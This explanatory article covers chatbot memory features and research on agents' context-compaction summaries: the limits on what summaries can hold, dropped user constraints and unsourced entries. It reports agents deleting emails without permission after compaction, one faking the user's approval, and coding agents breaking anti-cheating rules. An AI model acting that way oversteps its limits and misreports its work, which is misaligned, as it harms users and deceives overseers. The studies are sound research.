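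Some of those inferences are small. One person asked for cheap meals that would give more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. Another wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and the saved entry was "User likes Nirvana". That is a reasonable guess, but the person could have been choosing music for a friend.

A low rating doesn't always mean the entry is wrong. In one example, a person uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the person's name. GPT-4o, which had access only to the message, rated the entry unsupported, though the name could easily have been in the file.

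Another entry may record ChatGPT's own words. A user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to "something more interesting", and the resulting memory listed it as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The request didn't contain that occupation, so ChatGPT may have proposed it and then saved it as a fact.

Fifty-two percent of the entries mention a mental state, most often something the user wants. Even an entry that hints at an earlier exchange tends to describe the user. For example, one entry records that the user didn't know what a Gantt chart was and learned that it is a project management tool. ChatGPT could infer from this that it had once explained Gantt charts, but not how it explained them or whether the explanation was right.

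The sample is small and far from representative. Dash and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third of the 80 participants lived in the United States, most of the rest lived in Europe, and 58 were men. People who agree to donate their chats may use ChatGPT differently from those who refuse. The analysis covers only entries saved through the bio tool, not memories that dreaming produces in the background. The paper appeared before Dreaming V3, so its percentages don't describe the current system.

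### What users can inspect

Dash and colleagues worked from raw data exports, which few users request. Most people see only what the product shows them in its settings or beside an answer.

| Product | What the user can open | What may be missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, newer memory | A high-level summary, and sources below some answers | Less relevant details, and some factors that shaped the answer |
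| ChatGPT, older saved memories | A list of entries | Information that ChatGPT draws from chat history |
| Claude | Every topic file, and citations to past chats | Past chats that no topic file mentions but a search can reach |
| Gemini | A summary of major details, and a history of changes | Smaller details, and information in connected apps |

OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources the product doesn't display individually. The "Sources" list under an answer may also leave out factors that shaped the response, and it doesn't appear in conversations shared through a link.

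OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT for details missing from the summary, but the reply is another self-report, and users can't use the summary to check those details.

Anthropic goes further and promises that everything Claude remembers is in the list of topics, where the user can read, edit or delete each file. This promise covers stored memory but not the past conversations that Claude can search. Claude might therefore find a restaurant's name in an old chat and mention it, even though the name is in no topic file. The answer should then include a citation that links to the chat.

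Gemini produces its memory summary when the user opens the page. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a bulleted list of major details, available to people in the United States with a paid plan. Gemini also records when anyone changed the list. In TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, a reporter found that Gemini had confused actual interests with experiments the reporter had run on it. One person's experience can't show how common this mistake is, but it happens because a message written to test the assistant looks much like one about the user's life.

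Labels that show the source of an answer can also be wrong. In its instructions for saved notes, Google tells users to look for "Your saved info" below a response, but warns that Gemini may display the label by mistake. OpenAI warns that sources may be missing. A label is therefore useful evidence of where a statement came from, but neither its presence nor its absence is conclusive.

Letting users correct a memory makes it harder to find out later what it used to contain. Once a user rewrites a topic file, Claude applies the new text to every later conversation. On Team and Enterprise accounts, Anthropic doesn't log individual members' edits. Gemini's change history and the version history in some ChatGPT plans keep more of a record of changes.

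### Memories that outlast the chat

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from conversations, so deleting a chat doesn't delete them. This has been true since the feature's first year, when OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". OpenAI now tells users who want to remove a fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it. They must also remove the fact from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps.

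Anthropic has changed what happens to Claude's memory when a user deletes a conversation. The older version removed deleted conversations from its summary within 24 hours. The current version keeps its topic files when a conversation expires or the user deletes it, although the user can delete the files individually.

In March 2026, Google told Gemini users that to keep Gemini from finding a fact, they should delete every chat and disconnect every app that contains it. If a user does only one of these, Gemini might still find the fact in a past chat or a connected app.

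An assistant can therefore state something whose source no longer exists. Suppose the user from the Singapore example deletes the luggage chat in September, but the line "User went to Singapore in July 2026" stays in ChatGPT's memory. If she asks ChatGPT in October how it knows about the trip, the model receives that line without the conversation it came from.

ChatGPT could accurately reply that it has a stored note but can't see where the note came from. "You told me about it" would be wrong here, because she had only said that she was planning to go, though it would often be a good guess, since most entries reflect what users said. If she looks through her chats, she will find nothing about Singapore. She might conclude that ChatGPT made the trip up or read about it in her email, and without the missing chat she would have no way to find out.

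Deleting a chat also removes the evidence of whether a memory entry records what the user said or what the system inferred. While the chat about bands exists, anyone who reads it can see that the system inferred "User likes Nirvana" from a request for similar music. Once the chat is deleted, the entry looks the same as one based on the sentence "I like Nirvana".

If a user deletes a saved memory but keeps the chat, the fact stays in the conversation history, where ChatGPT may find it again. OpenAI also notes that if a user turns Memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats, so a fact the user deleted from saved memories can return.

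### When the assistant reports no memory

An assistant may also have no record of a conversation that took place. ChatGPT's temporary chats can use existing memories if the user allows it, but they never create or update any. Claude leaves its incognito chats out of memory and search. Engadget reports that Gemini chats disappear after 72 hours if the user turns off the setting that saves activity.

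Boundaries within a product can also keep a search from finding an earlier conversation. When a user asks Claude about a past discussion, it searches either the chats outside all projects or the chats within one project, so a question asked in the wrong place can return nothing even though the conversation still exists. ChatGPT offers a similar restriction for projects, and it searches the user's history only when it predicts that the context will help.

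In all these cases, the system can accurately say "I can't find that conversation," but a failed search isn't enough evidence to say "We never discussed that."

ChatGPT can also store information that it avoids mentioning. Where available, the "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a topic, but OpenAI states that it doesn't delete the original source. A user who selects it and never sees the topic mentioned again might reasonably believe that ChatGPT has deleted the information.

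According to Anthropic, Claude saves memories about sensitive topics, such as health or religion, only if the user opts in, and it displays a notice each time it does. It never saves certain details, including government ID numbers and criminal history, and it tells users when it can't save something for that reason.

A notice from the software is better evidence that a memory was saved than the assistant's own promise to remember. In an example from OpenAI's help pages that Dash and colleagues reproduce, a user writes "I prefer work life balance." The app displays "Updated saved memory", which marks a change to the list of saved memories, and ChatGPT replies that it will keep the preference in mind. A user who sees only the reply needs to open the list to find out whether ChatGPT saved anything.

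## The mathematical limit on what a summary can answer

Like a chat product's memory profile, a compaction summary has limited space and is written before the user asks a question, so some questions will concern details it left out. Tirmazi and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of the smallest summary that can answer a given range of questions at a given error rate, whichever model writes it.

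### A message sent before the question

Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how many bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the input. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) starts with the one-way case, where a sender, Alice, transmits a single message to a receiver, Bob, who cannot reply. Compaction has the same structure, with Alice as the model that writes the summary with the history in view and Bob as the model that later receives the summary and the user's question, but not the history.

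Tirmazi and colleagues describe a single compaction as a game in three steps:

1. An adversary chooses the history, a set X of items such as file names, error messages and decisions.
2. A "condenser" turns the history into a message of at most B bits, m = Cond(X).
3. A question q arrives, and an "interpreter" answers from the message and the question alone, a = Int(m, q).

Each answer earns a score between 0 and 1, and the error is 1 minus the score. Their first theorem states that the smallest budget B that keeps the error at or below ε is

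B_min(ε) = R→_ε(Π)

Here Π is the problem in which Alice holds X and Bob holds q, and R→_ε(Π) is the length of the shortest one-way message that lets Bob answer with error at most ε.

The proof is short because both sides of the equation describe the same pair of functions. Given any compaction method, Alice can run its condenser and Bob its interpreter, and their error on each history and question will match the method's. Given any one-way protocol, a scaffold can use Alice's function as the condenser and Bob's as the interpreter. A shorter message on either side would therefore give a shorter message on the other. If the method involves random choices, the same argument applies to each outcome, so the averages match.

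The theorem is useful because computer scientists have already worked out R→ for many kinds of question, and the theorem applies those results to summaries. It covers average error, when the history and question come from a known probability distribution, and worst-case error, when an adversary picks the hardest question without seeing the summary. It does not cover an auditor who reads the summary and then asks about whatever seems to be missing.

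### Copying and rewriting

Tirmazi and colleagues divide compaction methods into two classes, selection and generation. Selection keeps some of the original items and drops the rest, so the result is as large as the kept items combined. Generation can produce any message that fits the size limit, including sentences that aren't in the history. OpenAI's setting that keeps only recent messages uses selection, the summaries in Codex and Gemini CLI use generation, and Claude Code and OpenCode use both.

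A generator could always copy what a selector would keep, so it never needs more space, and sometimes it needs much less. The researchers show the difference with a catalogue of n items, each of which takes log2 n bits to write down. The history contains some of the items, and the question is which ones. A generator can send one bit per catalogue item, 1 for present and 0 for absent, which takes n bits. A selector that always answers correctly needs n log2 n bits. With 1,024 items, that is 1,024 bits for the generator and 10,240 for the selector.

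The selector needs this much because it must keep a different subset of items for each possible history, or two histories would look the same afterwards. There are exactly as many histories as subsets, so the selector must use every subset, including the entire catalogue. It can keep only items that the history contains, so it keeps the entire catalogue when the history contains all n items.

An agent's summary can use the same shortcut by stating that the agent updated every file in a folder except config.py. A selector would have to keep the record of each update. But a model that can write new sentences can also write false ones, and the theorem doesn't account for this because it concerns only how much space the best possible writer would need.

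### Why "Did you ever do X?" is expensive

Many questions about an agent's past have the form "Did you ever do X?", where X might be changing a certain file, running a certain command or contacting a certain server. Mathematically, these are set-membership questions. Out of U things the user might ask about, the agent did a set of N, and the question is whether one particular thing belongs to that set.

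A summary that can answer every such question correctly must identify the whole set, for the same reason as in the Hangman proof. If two different sets of changes led to the same summary, some file would be in one set but not the other, and the model could not answer correctly about that file in both cases.

The summary must therefore be different for every possible set. The number of ways to choose N things from U is written C(U, N), and telling that many possibilities apart takes

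log2 C(U, N) ≥ N log2(U/N) bits

The second expression is smaller but easier to calculate. It follows because C(U, N) is a product of N fractions, U/N × (U − 1)/(N − 1) and so on, each at least U/N.

For example, an agent might rename a function throughout a repository of 20,000 files, changing 400 of them. The simple formula gives 400 × log2(50), or about 2,260 bits. The table compares this with several ways to record the changes.

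| Record of the 400 changed files | Bits |
|---|---|
| File paths in plain text, at 40 characters each | 128,000 |
| One bit for each file in the repository | 20,000 |
| A list of file numbers, at 15 bits each | 6,000 |
| The shortest code that can identify any such set | About 2,820 |
| The simple lower bound, N log2(U/N) | About 2,260 |

A record of 2,820 bits would fit in about 350 characters if every character carried a full eight bits, which readable English never does. The bound also assumes that every set of 400 files is equally likely to have changed. If the agent changed exactly the files in one folder, the folder's name would be enough to identify them.

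A question takes far fewer bits to answer if it can be checked against the full history. In INDEX, a problem in Roughgarden's notes, Alice holds a string of n bits and Bob wants to know one of them. If only Alice can send a message, its length must grow in proportion to n. If Bob can first tell her which position he wants, about log2 n bits are enough. For a repository of 20,000 files, he would send a 15-bit file number and get a one-bit answer. An agent has this advantage if it can search its saved transcript after the user asks a question, but not if it has only a summary.

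Questions about whole lists are even harder. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that records which outside packages a project depends on. A user later asks whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. Because that list could consist of any single package, the summary must again contain enough information to identify every package the project uses. The researchers show that if the list can be arbitrarily long, allowing a small error rate saves essentially no space over storing the packages outright.

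### Records that allow some errors

A record can be much smaller if it may sometimes be wrong. *Exact and Approximate Membership Testers* (Carter et al., 1978) compares the space a program needs to test set membership exactly with the space it needs if it must accept every member but may also accept a small fraction ε of outsiders. For a set of N members, the approximate test needs at least N log2(1/ε) bits in the worst case.

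A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom devised in 1970, comes close to this minimum. It is a row of bits, all 0 at first. To record an item, software sets the bits at several positions to 1. It computes those positions with hash functions, formulas that each turn text into a seemingly random position in the row. To check an item, it computes the item's positions again. If any bit there is 0, the item is definitely not in the set. If all are 1, the item is probably in the set, but other items may have set those bits. For example, if main.py sets positions 3 and 9 and config.py sets positions 9 and 14, the filter will wrongly accept any unrecorded file that maps to 3 and 14.

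A Bloom filter takes about 1.44 × N log2(1/ε) bits, regardless of how many things the user might ask about. For the 400 changed files, a filter that wrongly accepts 1 percent of unchanged files would take about 3,830 bits, more than the exact record. Filters are more useful when the number of possible items is enormous, as with web addresses, because an exact record then needs more bits to identify each item.

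Small error rates add up when one question covers many items. If a filter has a 1 percent chance of wrongly accepting each package, and the user supplies a list of 200 flawed packages that the project doesn't use, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent.

### A test of Anthropic's compaction service

The minimum size for membership questions is known, so Tirmazi and colleagues could measure how far a real summarizer falls short of it. They tested the compaction service in Anthropic's API with Claude Opus 4.8. They drew 15,000 web addresses at random from a public dataset of malicious and harmless URLs and put them in the conversation as a list the assistant had already given. The list was about 500,000 tokens long, ten times the threshold they set for compaction.

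The researchers also told the model in the compaction prompt that it would have to answer membership questions from the summary alone, and instructed it to "Use whatever representation best achieves this." According to Anthropic, a custom prompt replaces the default one, so the model did not also have to record next steps or lessons learned.

After compaction, the researchers asked the model 200 questions, each in a separate request that contained only the compacted context. Each time, they reminded the model that it had listed a set of strings earlier in the conversation and asked whether a particular URL was among them. Half of the URLs came from the list and half from the rest of the dataset. The researchers ran the test with three random seeds, each with its own list and questions, and also ran a control in which the full list stayed in the context window. Sizes are in kilobits (thousands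 of bits), at eight bits per character.

| Run | Size of the record (kilobits) | "Yes" to URLs on the list | "Yes" to URLs not on the list | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 14.3 | 3% | 4% | 0.505 |
| Second seed | 13.6 | 21% | 28% | 0.535 |
| Third seed | 14.8 | 37% | 48% | 0.555 |
| Full list in view | 7,280 | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 0.5. With 200 questions, chance typically moves that rate by about 0.035, so none of the three results is clearly different from guessing. In the control, the same model answered 98 percent of the questions correctly, so compaction caused nearly all of the errors. In every control error, the model denied a URL that was still in its context.

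The runs also differed in how often the model said yes. After the first compaction it denied having listed almost all of the URLs, and after the third it claimed to have listed nearly half of those that were not on the list. In all three runs it said yes slightly less often to URLs that were on the list than to those that weren't. A user who saw only the first set of answers might conclude that the model forgets, and one who saw only the third might conclude that it tends to make things up. In both runs the model was guessing, and the different summaries led it to guess differently.

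All three summaries mentioned the loss, two with the phrase "I need to be honest about a fundamental limitation" and the third with similar wording. They then described the kinds of URL on the list, which included imitation PayPal pages, addresses that distribute malware, Wikipedia articles, genealogy sites and pages about hockey in Montreal. The second and third also listed kinds of URL for which the model should lean towards yes or no. These descriptions were of little use, because the URLs that weren't on the list came from the same dataset and looked much the same.

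A summary that notes such a gap would let a model reply that it can't tell. The researchers required a yes or a no, so the error rates measure how much information the summary lost, not whether the model would have made false claims if it could have declined to answer. The summary in the invoice session contained no such note.

### What the same space could have held

The first summary had 14.3 kilobits for 15,000 URLs, or about 0.95 bits for each. A Bloom filter never rejects a URL that is on the list, and only half of the questions concern URLs that are not. Its error rate on this test is therefore half its rate of false acceptances:

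½ × e^(−(ln 2)² × B/N) = ½ × e^(−0.480 × 0.953) ≈ 0.32

The table compares this with other uses of the same space.

| Use of 14.3 kilobits | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8's summary | 0.505 |
| Copying out as many whole URLs as fit, about 29 | 0.499 |
| A Bloom filter | About 0.32 |
| The best possible record that never rejects a listed URL | About 0.26 |
| The best possible record that may err in both directions | About 0.22 |

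The second row shows that selection can do little here. The average URL is about 61 characters long, so copying saves 29 URLs and loses the other 14,971.

Tirmazi and colleagues use the figure in the fourth row, ½ × 2^(−B/N), as their lower bound. It assumes that the record never rejects a listed URL, but a language model can make that mistake too. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, derive a bound that allows both kinds of error. If a record misses a fraction a of the true items and wrongly accepts a fraction b of the others, it needs at least

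(1 − a) log2((1 − a)/b) + a log2(a/(1 − b)) bits per item

when the true items are a tiny share of all the possible ones. With 0.95 bits per URL, the best mix is to miss about 15 percent of the listed URLs and wrongly accept about 30 percent of the others, which gives the 0.22 in the last row. Both bounds are for arbitrary sets. The URLs in the test share common domains and patterns, so a clever method might do better still.

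The comparison slightly favors the Bloom filter, because the filter uses all eight bits of each character and would look like gibberish. If it were limited to letters, digits and a couple of symbols, at six bits per character, its error rate at the same length would rise to about 0.35, which is still far better than guessing.

The model also didn't have to stop at 14 kilobits, since the researchers set no target length. To get the error rate down to 1 percent, a Bloom filter would have to wrongly accept only 2 percent of unlisted URLs:

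1.44 × 15,000 × log2(1/0.02) ≈ 122,000 bits

That is 122 kilobits, or about 20,000 characters in the six-bit format, which is less than 2 percent of the size of the original list. The summarizer correctly wrote that its summaries could not hold the list without loss, but they fell well short of what the space allowed. A somewhat longer record could have answered nearly every question.

Guo and Li also explain why a record that is short of space can lead to confident false claims. In their model, a program rates how likely each statement is to be true, and the penalty for a wrong rating rises steeply with confidence. With limited memory, the best strategy is to give every true statement the same high rating and most false ones a rating of zero. The remaining false statements get the same high rating as the true ones, and their share depends only on the memory available:

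share of false statements that look true = 2^(−bits per true statement)

With one bit of memory for each true statement, half of the false statements look true. With ten bits, about one in a thousand does. Requiring more confidence for a "yes" doesn't help, because the false statements that look true have exactly the same confidence rating as the true ones.

Guo and Li apply this to facts that a model stores in its weights during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers, and it used 14 to 22 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates. The mathematics applies to any limited record of which items belong to a set, including a summary. But it describes the best possible use of the available memory, and Opus 4.8's summaries were far from that.

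### From the bounds to real sessions

Tirmazi and colleagues present their test as a snapshot of one service with one model, prompt and dataset. Another model or prompt could do better. Anthropic has since changed the product, and its documentation now recommends compaction on demand over the threshold method the researchers used.

The task was also artificial. Few users need an agent to recognize any one of 15,000 arbitrary strings, and the events in a real session are not equally important. People are more likely to ask whether the tests passed than whether the agent opened a particular file. A summary that keeps the few facts people usually ask about could have a low average error and still fail on a rare question. Researchers therefore have to measure the losses in realistic tasks by experiment.

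The theory also covers only the number of bits a summary needs, not the computation needed to write or read it. The lower bounds still hold, because no model can recover information that the summary doesn't contain. But a Bloom filter of a certain size shows only that a good record of that size exists. Without tools, a language model would have to compute tens of thousands of hash positions without a mistake to write the record, and then more to answer each question. Tirmazi and colleagues leave open whether a model could reliably decode such a record from its context, and suggest that a tool outside the model could maintain it instead.

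Models can give inconsistent answers even about a plain list. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) reports tests that asked models whether an item belonged to a very small set they could see in full. The answers changed with the wording of the prompt, the order of the items and how closely the items were related in meaning.

The theorem covers a single compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues call this the most favourable case, because each later compaction can only lose more of the original history. They leave the rate of loss as an open problem. In an experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent read a long document in chunks, collected twelve facts and compacted its working memory at intervals. When each summary overwrote the last, the agent recalled between 33 and 56 percent of the facts, and the fewest when it compacted most often. With the same average budget but a memory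 from which it could retrieve the original facts, it recalled about 95 percent.

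## Experiments on what summaries lose and add

A summary much shorter than the history has to leave things out, but the theory doesn't predict what a real model will drop or whether it will add anything. In experiments from 2026, summaries usually kept the state of the work but often left out the user's instructions about how to do it. They also contained plans and interpretations that the summarizing model had added.

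### An inbox before and after compaction

A user constraint is an instruction about how to do a task, such as "ask before deleting", that stays in force until the user withdraws it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent still follows such an instruction after compaction. A reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's email prompted the study. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and had access to a mailbox of 460 emails. They asked it to suggest which ones to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool required no further approval, so only the instruction protected the emails.

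The scaffold compacted each session once it passed 100,000 tokens, before the agent had read the whole mailbox. The researchers ran 20 sessions up to this point and continued each one five times, each time with a different neutral message such as "Keep going." None gave permission to delete.

| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
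| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions share 20 histories and 20 summaries, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate trials would be. The zero in the first row, for example, comes from 20 distinct runs. But the last two rows can be compared closely, because both conditions started from the same summaries and mailboxes.

The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37 percent). The model left the instruction out of those 75 summaries even though the summarization prompt had a heading for "Constraints & Preferences".

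Restating the instruction did not stop every deletion. In one failure, the agent wrote text that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. If a later summary included the made-up approval without noting that the agent wrote it, the user would appear to have agreed.

### How often constraints survive

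Wang and colleagues also built CONPACT, a larger test of the same problem. They took long histories from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, an agent's tool-use sessions and web research sessions, inserted one of 15 constraints into each, and compacted them. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each compacted history still stated the constraint. A person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with all of them.

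The table shows the share of constraints that survived when they appeared in the user's first message. "Plain" is Anthropic's published prompt, which does not mention constraints, and "structured" is the prompt from the inbox experiment.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the five most recent turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
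| Gemma-4-E4B, plain | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, plain | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, plain | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, plain | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, structured | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure of 17 percent is the average of this table, where results range from 0 to 98 percent. Two of the eight methods don't write summaries, and without them the average is 23 percent. GPT-5.4-mini, the only proprietary model, averages 50 percent. The researchers tested it in fewer trials and on longer histories, about 220,000 tokens compared with 100,000 for the others.

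The chat results are an extreme case because each chat history joins about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, with the constraint in the first. The constraint began "For the rest of this session", but a summarizing model could still treat it as part of a conversation that ended long ago. That possibility can't explain the research results for the open-weight models, because each of those histories was a single session.

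Constraints survived better in shorter histories, with retention reaching about 90 percent in tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens. Summaries hardly grew with the history. With the structured prompt, gpt-oss-120b's summaries averaged 533 tokens for a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000, so each summary token had to represent about 19 tokens of history in the first case and about 158 in the second.

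Whether a constraint survived also depended on its position. The same model and prompt kept 36 percent of constraints from the first message of a tool-use session, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last message before compaction. When the researchers halved the length of the history, these figures rose to 59, 70 and 81 percent. They attribute the pattern to distance from the summarization request, which comes at the end. The summarizer is therefore most likely to miss constraints that users set at the start of a long session.

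Careful wording helped only a little. In the same tool-use sessions, retention rose from 24 to 38 percent when the researchers introduced the constraint with "This is an important constraint", to 36 percent with "For the rest of this session", and to 37 percent with both phrases. Repeating a constraint also helped, mostly in the first ten repetitions.

To check whether the loss depended on inserting the constraints artificially, the researchers collected 126 constraints that people had written in real bug reports and feature requests, along with the sessions in which coding agents worked on those reports and requests. No method kept more than 28.6 percent of these constraints. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved 17.5 percent, far more than in the artificial histories, because some agents had repeated the constraint while they worked.

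### Rules lost over repeated compactions

CONPACT compacts each history once, while Salle and colleagues followed stronger models through tasks that required many compactions. In ProgramBench, one of their tests, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules against cheating: the agent must write an original implementation, must not copy the original program and must not use the internet. The summarization prompt listed "constraints, or preferences that should persist" among the things to keep.

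On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each summary still stated each rule. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels. In most of their disagreements, the model had counted a lost rule as kept, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

| Model | Average number of rules missing per summary | Summaries missing all three |
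|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The two GPT models usually compacted far more often than Claude, so the averages for later summaries come mostly from models that dropped more rules to begin with. This change in the mix of models probably accounts for part of the rise in dropped rules over time. The rest is to be expected, since each summary builds on the one before.

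Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded work between people and agents. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, then checked in a separate step whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81 percent overall, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of instruction.

| Kind of instruction | Invented example | Dropped |
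|---|---|---|
| What to build | "Show a warning if the file is empty" | 6.2% |
| How to work | "Stop for review after each step" | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | "Don't touch the login code" | 36.8% |

A second judge, from a different company's model family, put the overall loss at 24.5 percent instead of 19, with the same broad pattern.

The 81 percent is much higher than Wang and colleagues' 17 percent, partly because the two teams counted different things. More than a third of the SWE-chat constraints described the product itself, information a summary has to include for the work to continue. Wang and colleagues' 15 constraints were instructions unrelated to the surrounding task, such as "use metric, not imperial." The SWE-chat sessions also used different models and a different scaffold. Both studies still found that instructions about how to work were among the most likely to disappear.

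This kind of loss can make a self-report false with nothing to indicate the error. If the user in the invoice session asks, "Did you follow all my instructions?", the agent can check its work only against the instructions it still has. Its summary left out the instruction about deleting files, so the agent could break that instruction and still sincerely answer yes.

### Whether lost rules lead to violations

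Omitting a rule from a summary does no harm if the agent never has a chance to break it. Salle and colleagues therefore checked whether agents broke rules more often after a summary had omitted them.

On ProgramBench, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before their first compaction, so compaction could not have caused most of the violations. The GPT models mostly broke rules that a summary had already dropped. But their summaries dropped most rules at nearly every compaction, so almost any later violation would have involved a dropped rule, whether or not the omission caused it.

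A better comparison counts how often the agent broke each rule between one compaction and the next. The table gives this count for ProgramBench, excluding runs with earlier violations, and a similar count for the SWE-chat constraints that came up again after compaction.

| Setting | Broken after the summary dropped it | Broken after the summary kept it |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |
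| SWE-chat | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |

Both differences are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33 and p = 0.28). Half of the dropped SWE-chat constraints never came up again, which left few cases to compare. Salle and colleagues don't claim that dropped rules cause violations.

The inbox experiment is stronger evidence that they can. Restating the instruction was the only difference between the two conditions after compaction, and it reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The task also pushed the agent towards the forbidden act, since an agent asked to find emails worth deleting can easily go on to delete them. On ProgramBench, the only rule that agents broke after compaction in these comparisons was the ban on internet access.

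CONPACT also distinguishes a missing record from one that the model fails to use. After compacting a history, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a new request and two possible responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. These results are for tool-use sessions that the same model had summarized with the plain prompt.

| What the model received | Chose the response that obeyed |
|---|---|
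| Full history without the constraint | 46.1% |
| Full history with the constraint | 65.1% |
| Summary | 58.5% |
| Summary, with the constraint added just before the request | 98.3% |

Compaction lowered obedience by about 7 points. The gap between the second and last rows is 33 points, even though the model had the constraint in its input both times. Most of the shortfall on this test therefore came from the model failing to use an instruction in a long history, which better summaries alone would not fix.

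Compaction caused a larger loss when the model had to act than when it chose between two answers. On six constraints where its behaviour showed whether it had complied, the model obeyed 73 percent of the time with the full history, 32 percent with the summary and nearly 100 percent when the researchers restated the constraint.

### Entries without a source

Summaries also contain things that nobody told the agent. Min and Chen analysed 26,881 entries in 667 summaries, which GPT-5.6 Luna wrote using OpenClaw's prompt. The same model had carried out the tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps such as messages, notes and payments. The researchers counted an entry as supported if its content came from an app's output or from the previous summary.

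| Section of the summary | Entries | Share without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All sections | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Names, numbers and file paths almost always had a source, while most to-dos did not. To-dos and pending requests made up 15 percent of the entries but about 60 percent of those without a source.

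To label so many entries, Min and Chen used Jev, a model that takes a yes-or-no question and outputs a probability instead of text. They gave it each entry with the relevant evidence and counted the entry as unsupported if it scored below 0.5. Against annotated labels, Jev had an AUROC of 0.905, which means it scores a randomly chosen supported entry higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one about 90 percent of the time.

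At the 0.5 threshold, however, Jev errs mostly by missing sources that exist. In the researchers' check, it accepted only 64.2 percent of supported entries, so Min and Chen present the shares in the table as upper bounds.

The definition of an unsupported entry also affects the figures. It does not count the user's original request as a source, because in these tasks the request stays in view after compaction and the summary does not need to repeat it. An entry that accurately restates the request can therefore count as unsupported. Since pending user requests come from the user rather than an app, the 86.1 percent figure for them is a poor measure of invented content.

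The definition can undercount invented entries because it treats the previous summary as a source. If one summary invents an entry and the next copies it, the copy counts as supported. Among decisions and to-dos, 54.9 percent were unsupported in first summaries, compared with 38.7 percent across all summaries. Some of that drop may come from later summaries repeating earlier ones rather than from better evidence.

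Min and Chen found that 90.6 percent of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2 percent of supported ones. Most of the unsupported entries were reasonable plans or interpretations. They are a problem for self-report because an agent can misstate where they came from. The agent in the invoice session, for example, could wrongly tell the user that she had asked for the log-file plan.

Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos reappeared in the next summary, and about 5 percent remained three summaries later. But the model kept writing new ones, so each new summary contained about four. An agent asked about its plan from an hour ago may therefore have only its latest plan to report.

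Min and Chen also traced failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. Of 44 failures in 270 runs, they set aside nine because the task's reference solution was inconsistent with its data. In 29 of the other 35, the failing action carried out an entry in the summary. Environment outputs supported only four of these entries, contradicted three, and gave no support for the other 22.

In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a to-do to send a comma-separated list of movies, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend didn't want. If the user had asked what the agent's instructions were, the summary would have supported the wrong answer.

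The figure of 29 out of 35 is less conclusive than it sounds. An agent working from a summary often follows its entries in successful runs as well as failed ones, and the analysis includes no count of how often this happened in the successful runs. The failures also cluster in ten task scenarios. If each kind of failure is counted once per scenario, 15 of 19 followed an entry. Language models did the tracing under a written protocol, and two rounds of tracing agreed on every run. Min and Chen also removed the unsupported entries and reran the tasks, which is a better test of whether those entries do harm.

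### From tentative findings to firm answers

A summary can also make a finding sound more certain than it was. For example, "The retry test may be failing because of the time limit" can become "the retry test fails because of the time limit." The agent would then report a guess as something it had established. Some failures in Min and Chen's analysis came from entries that presented a partial result as complete.

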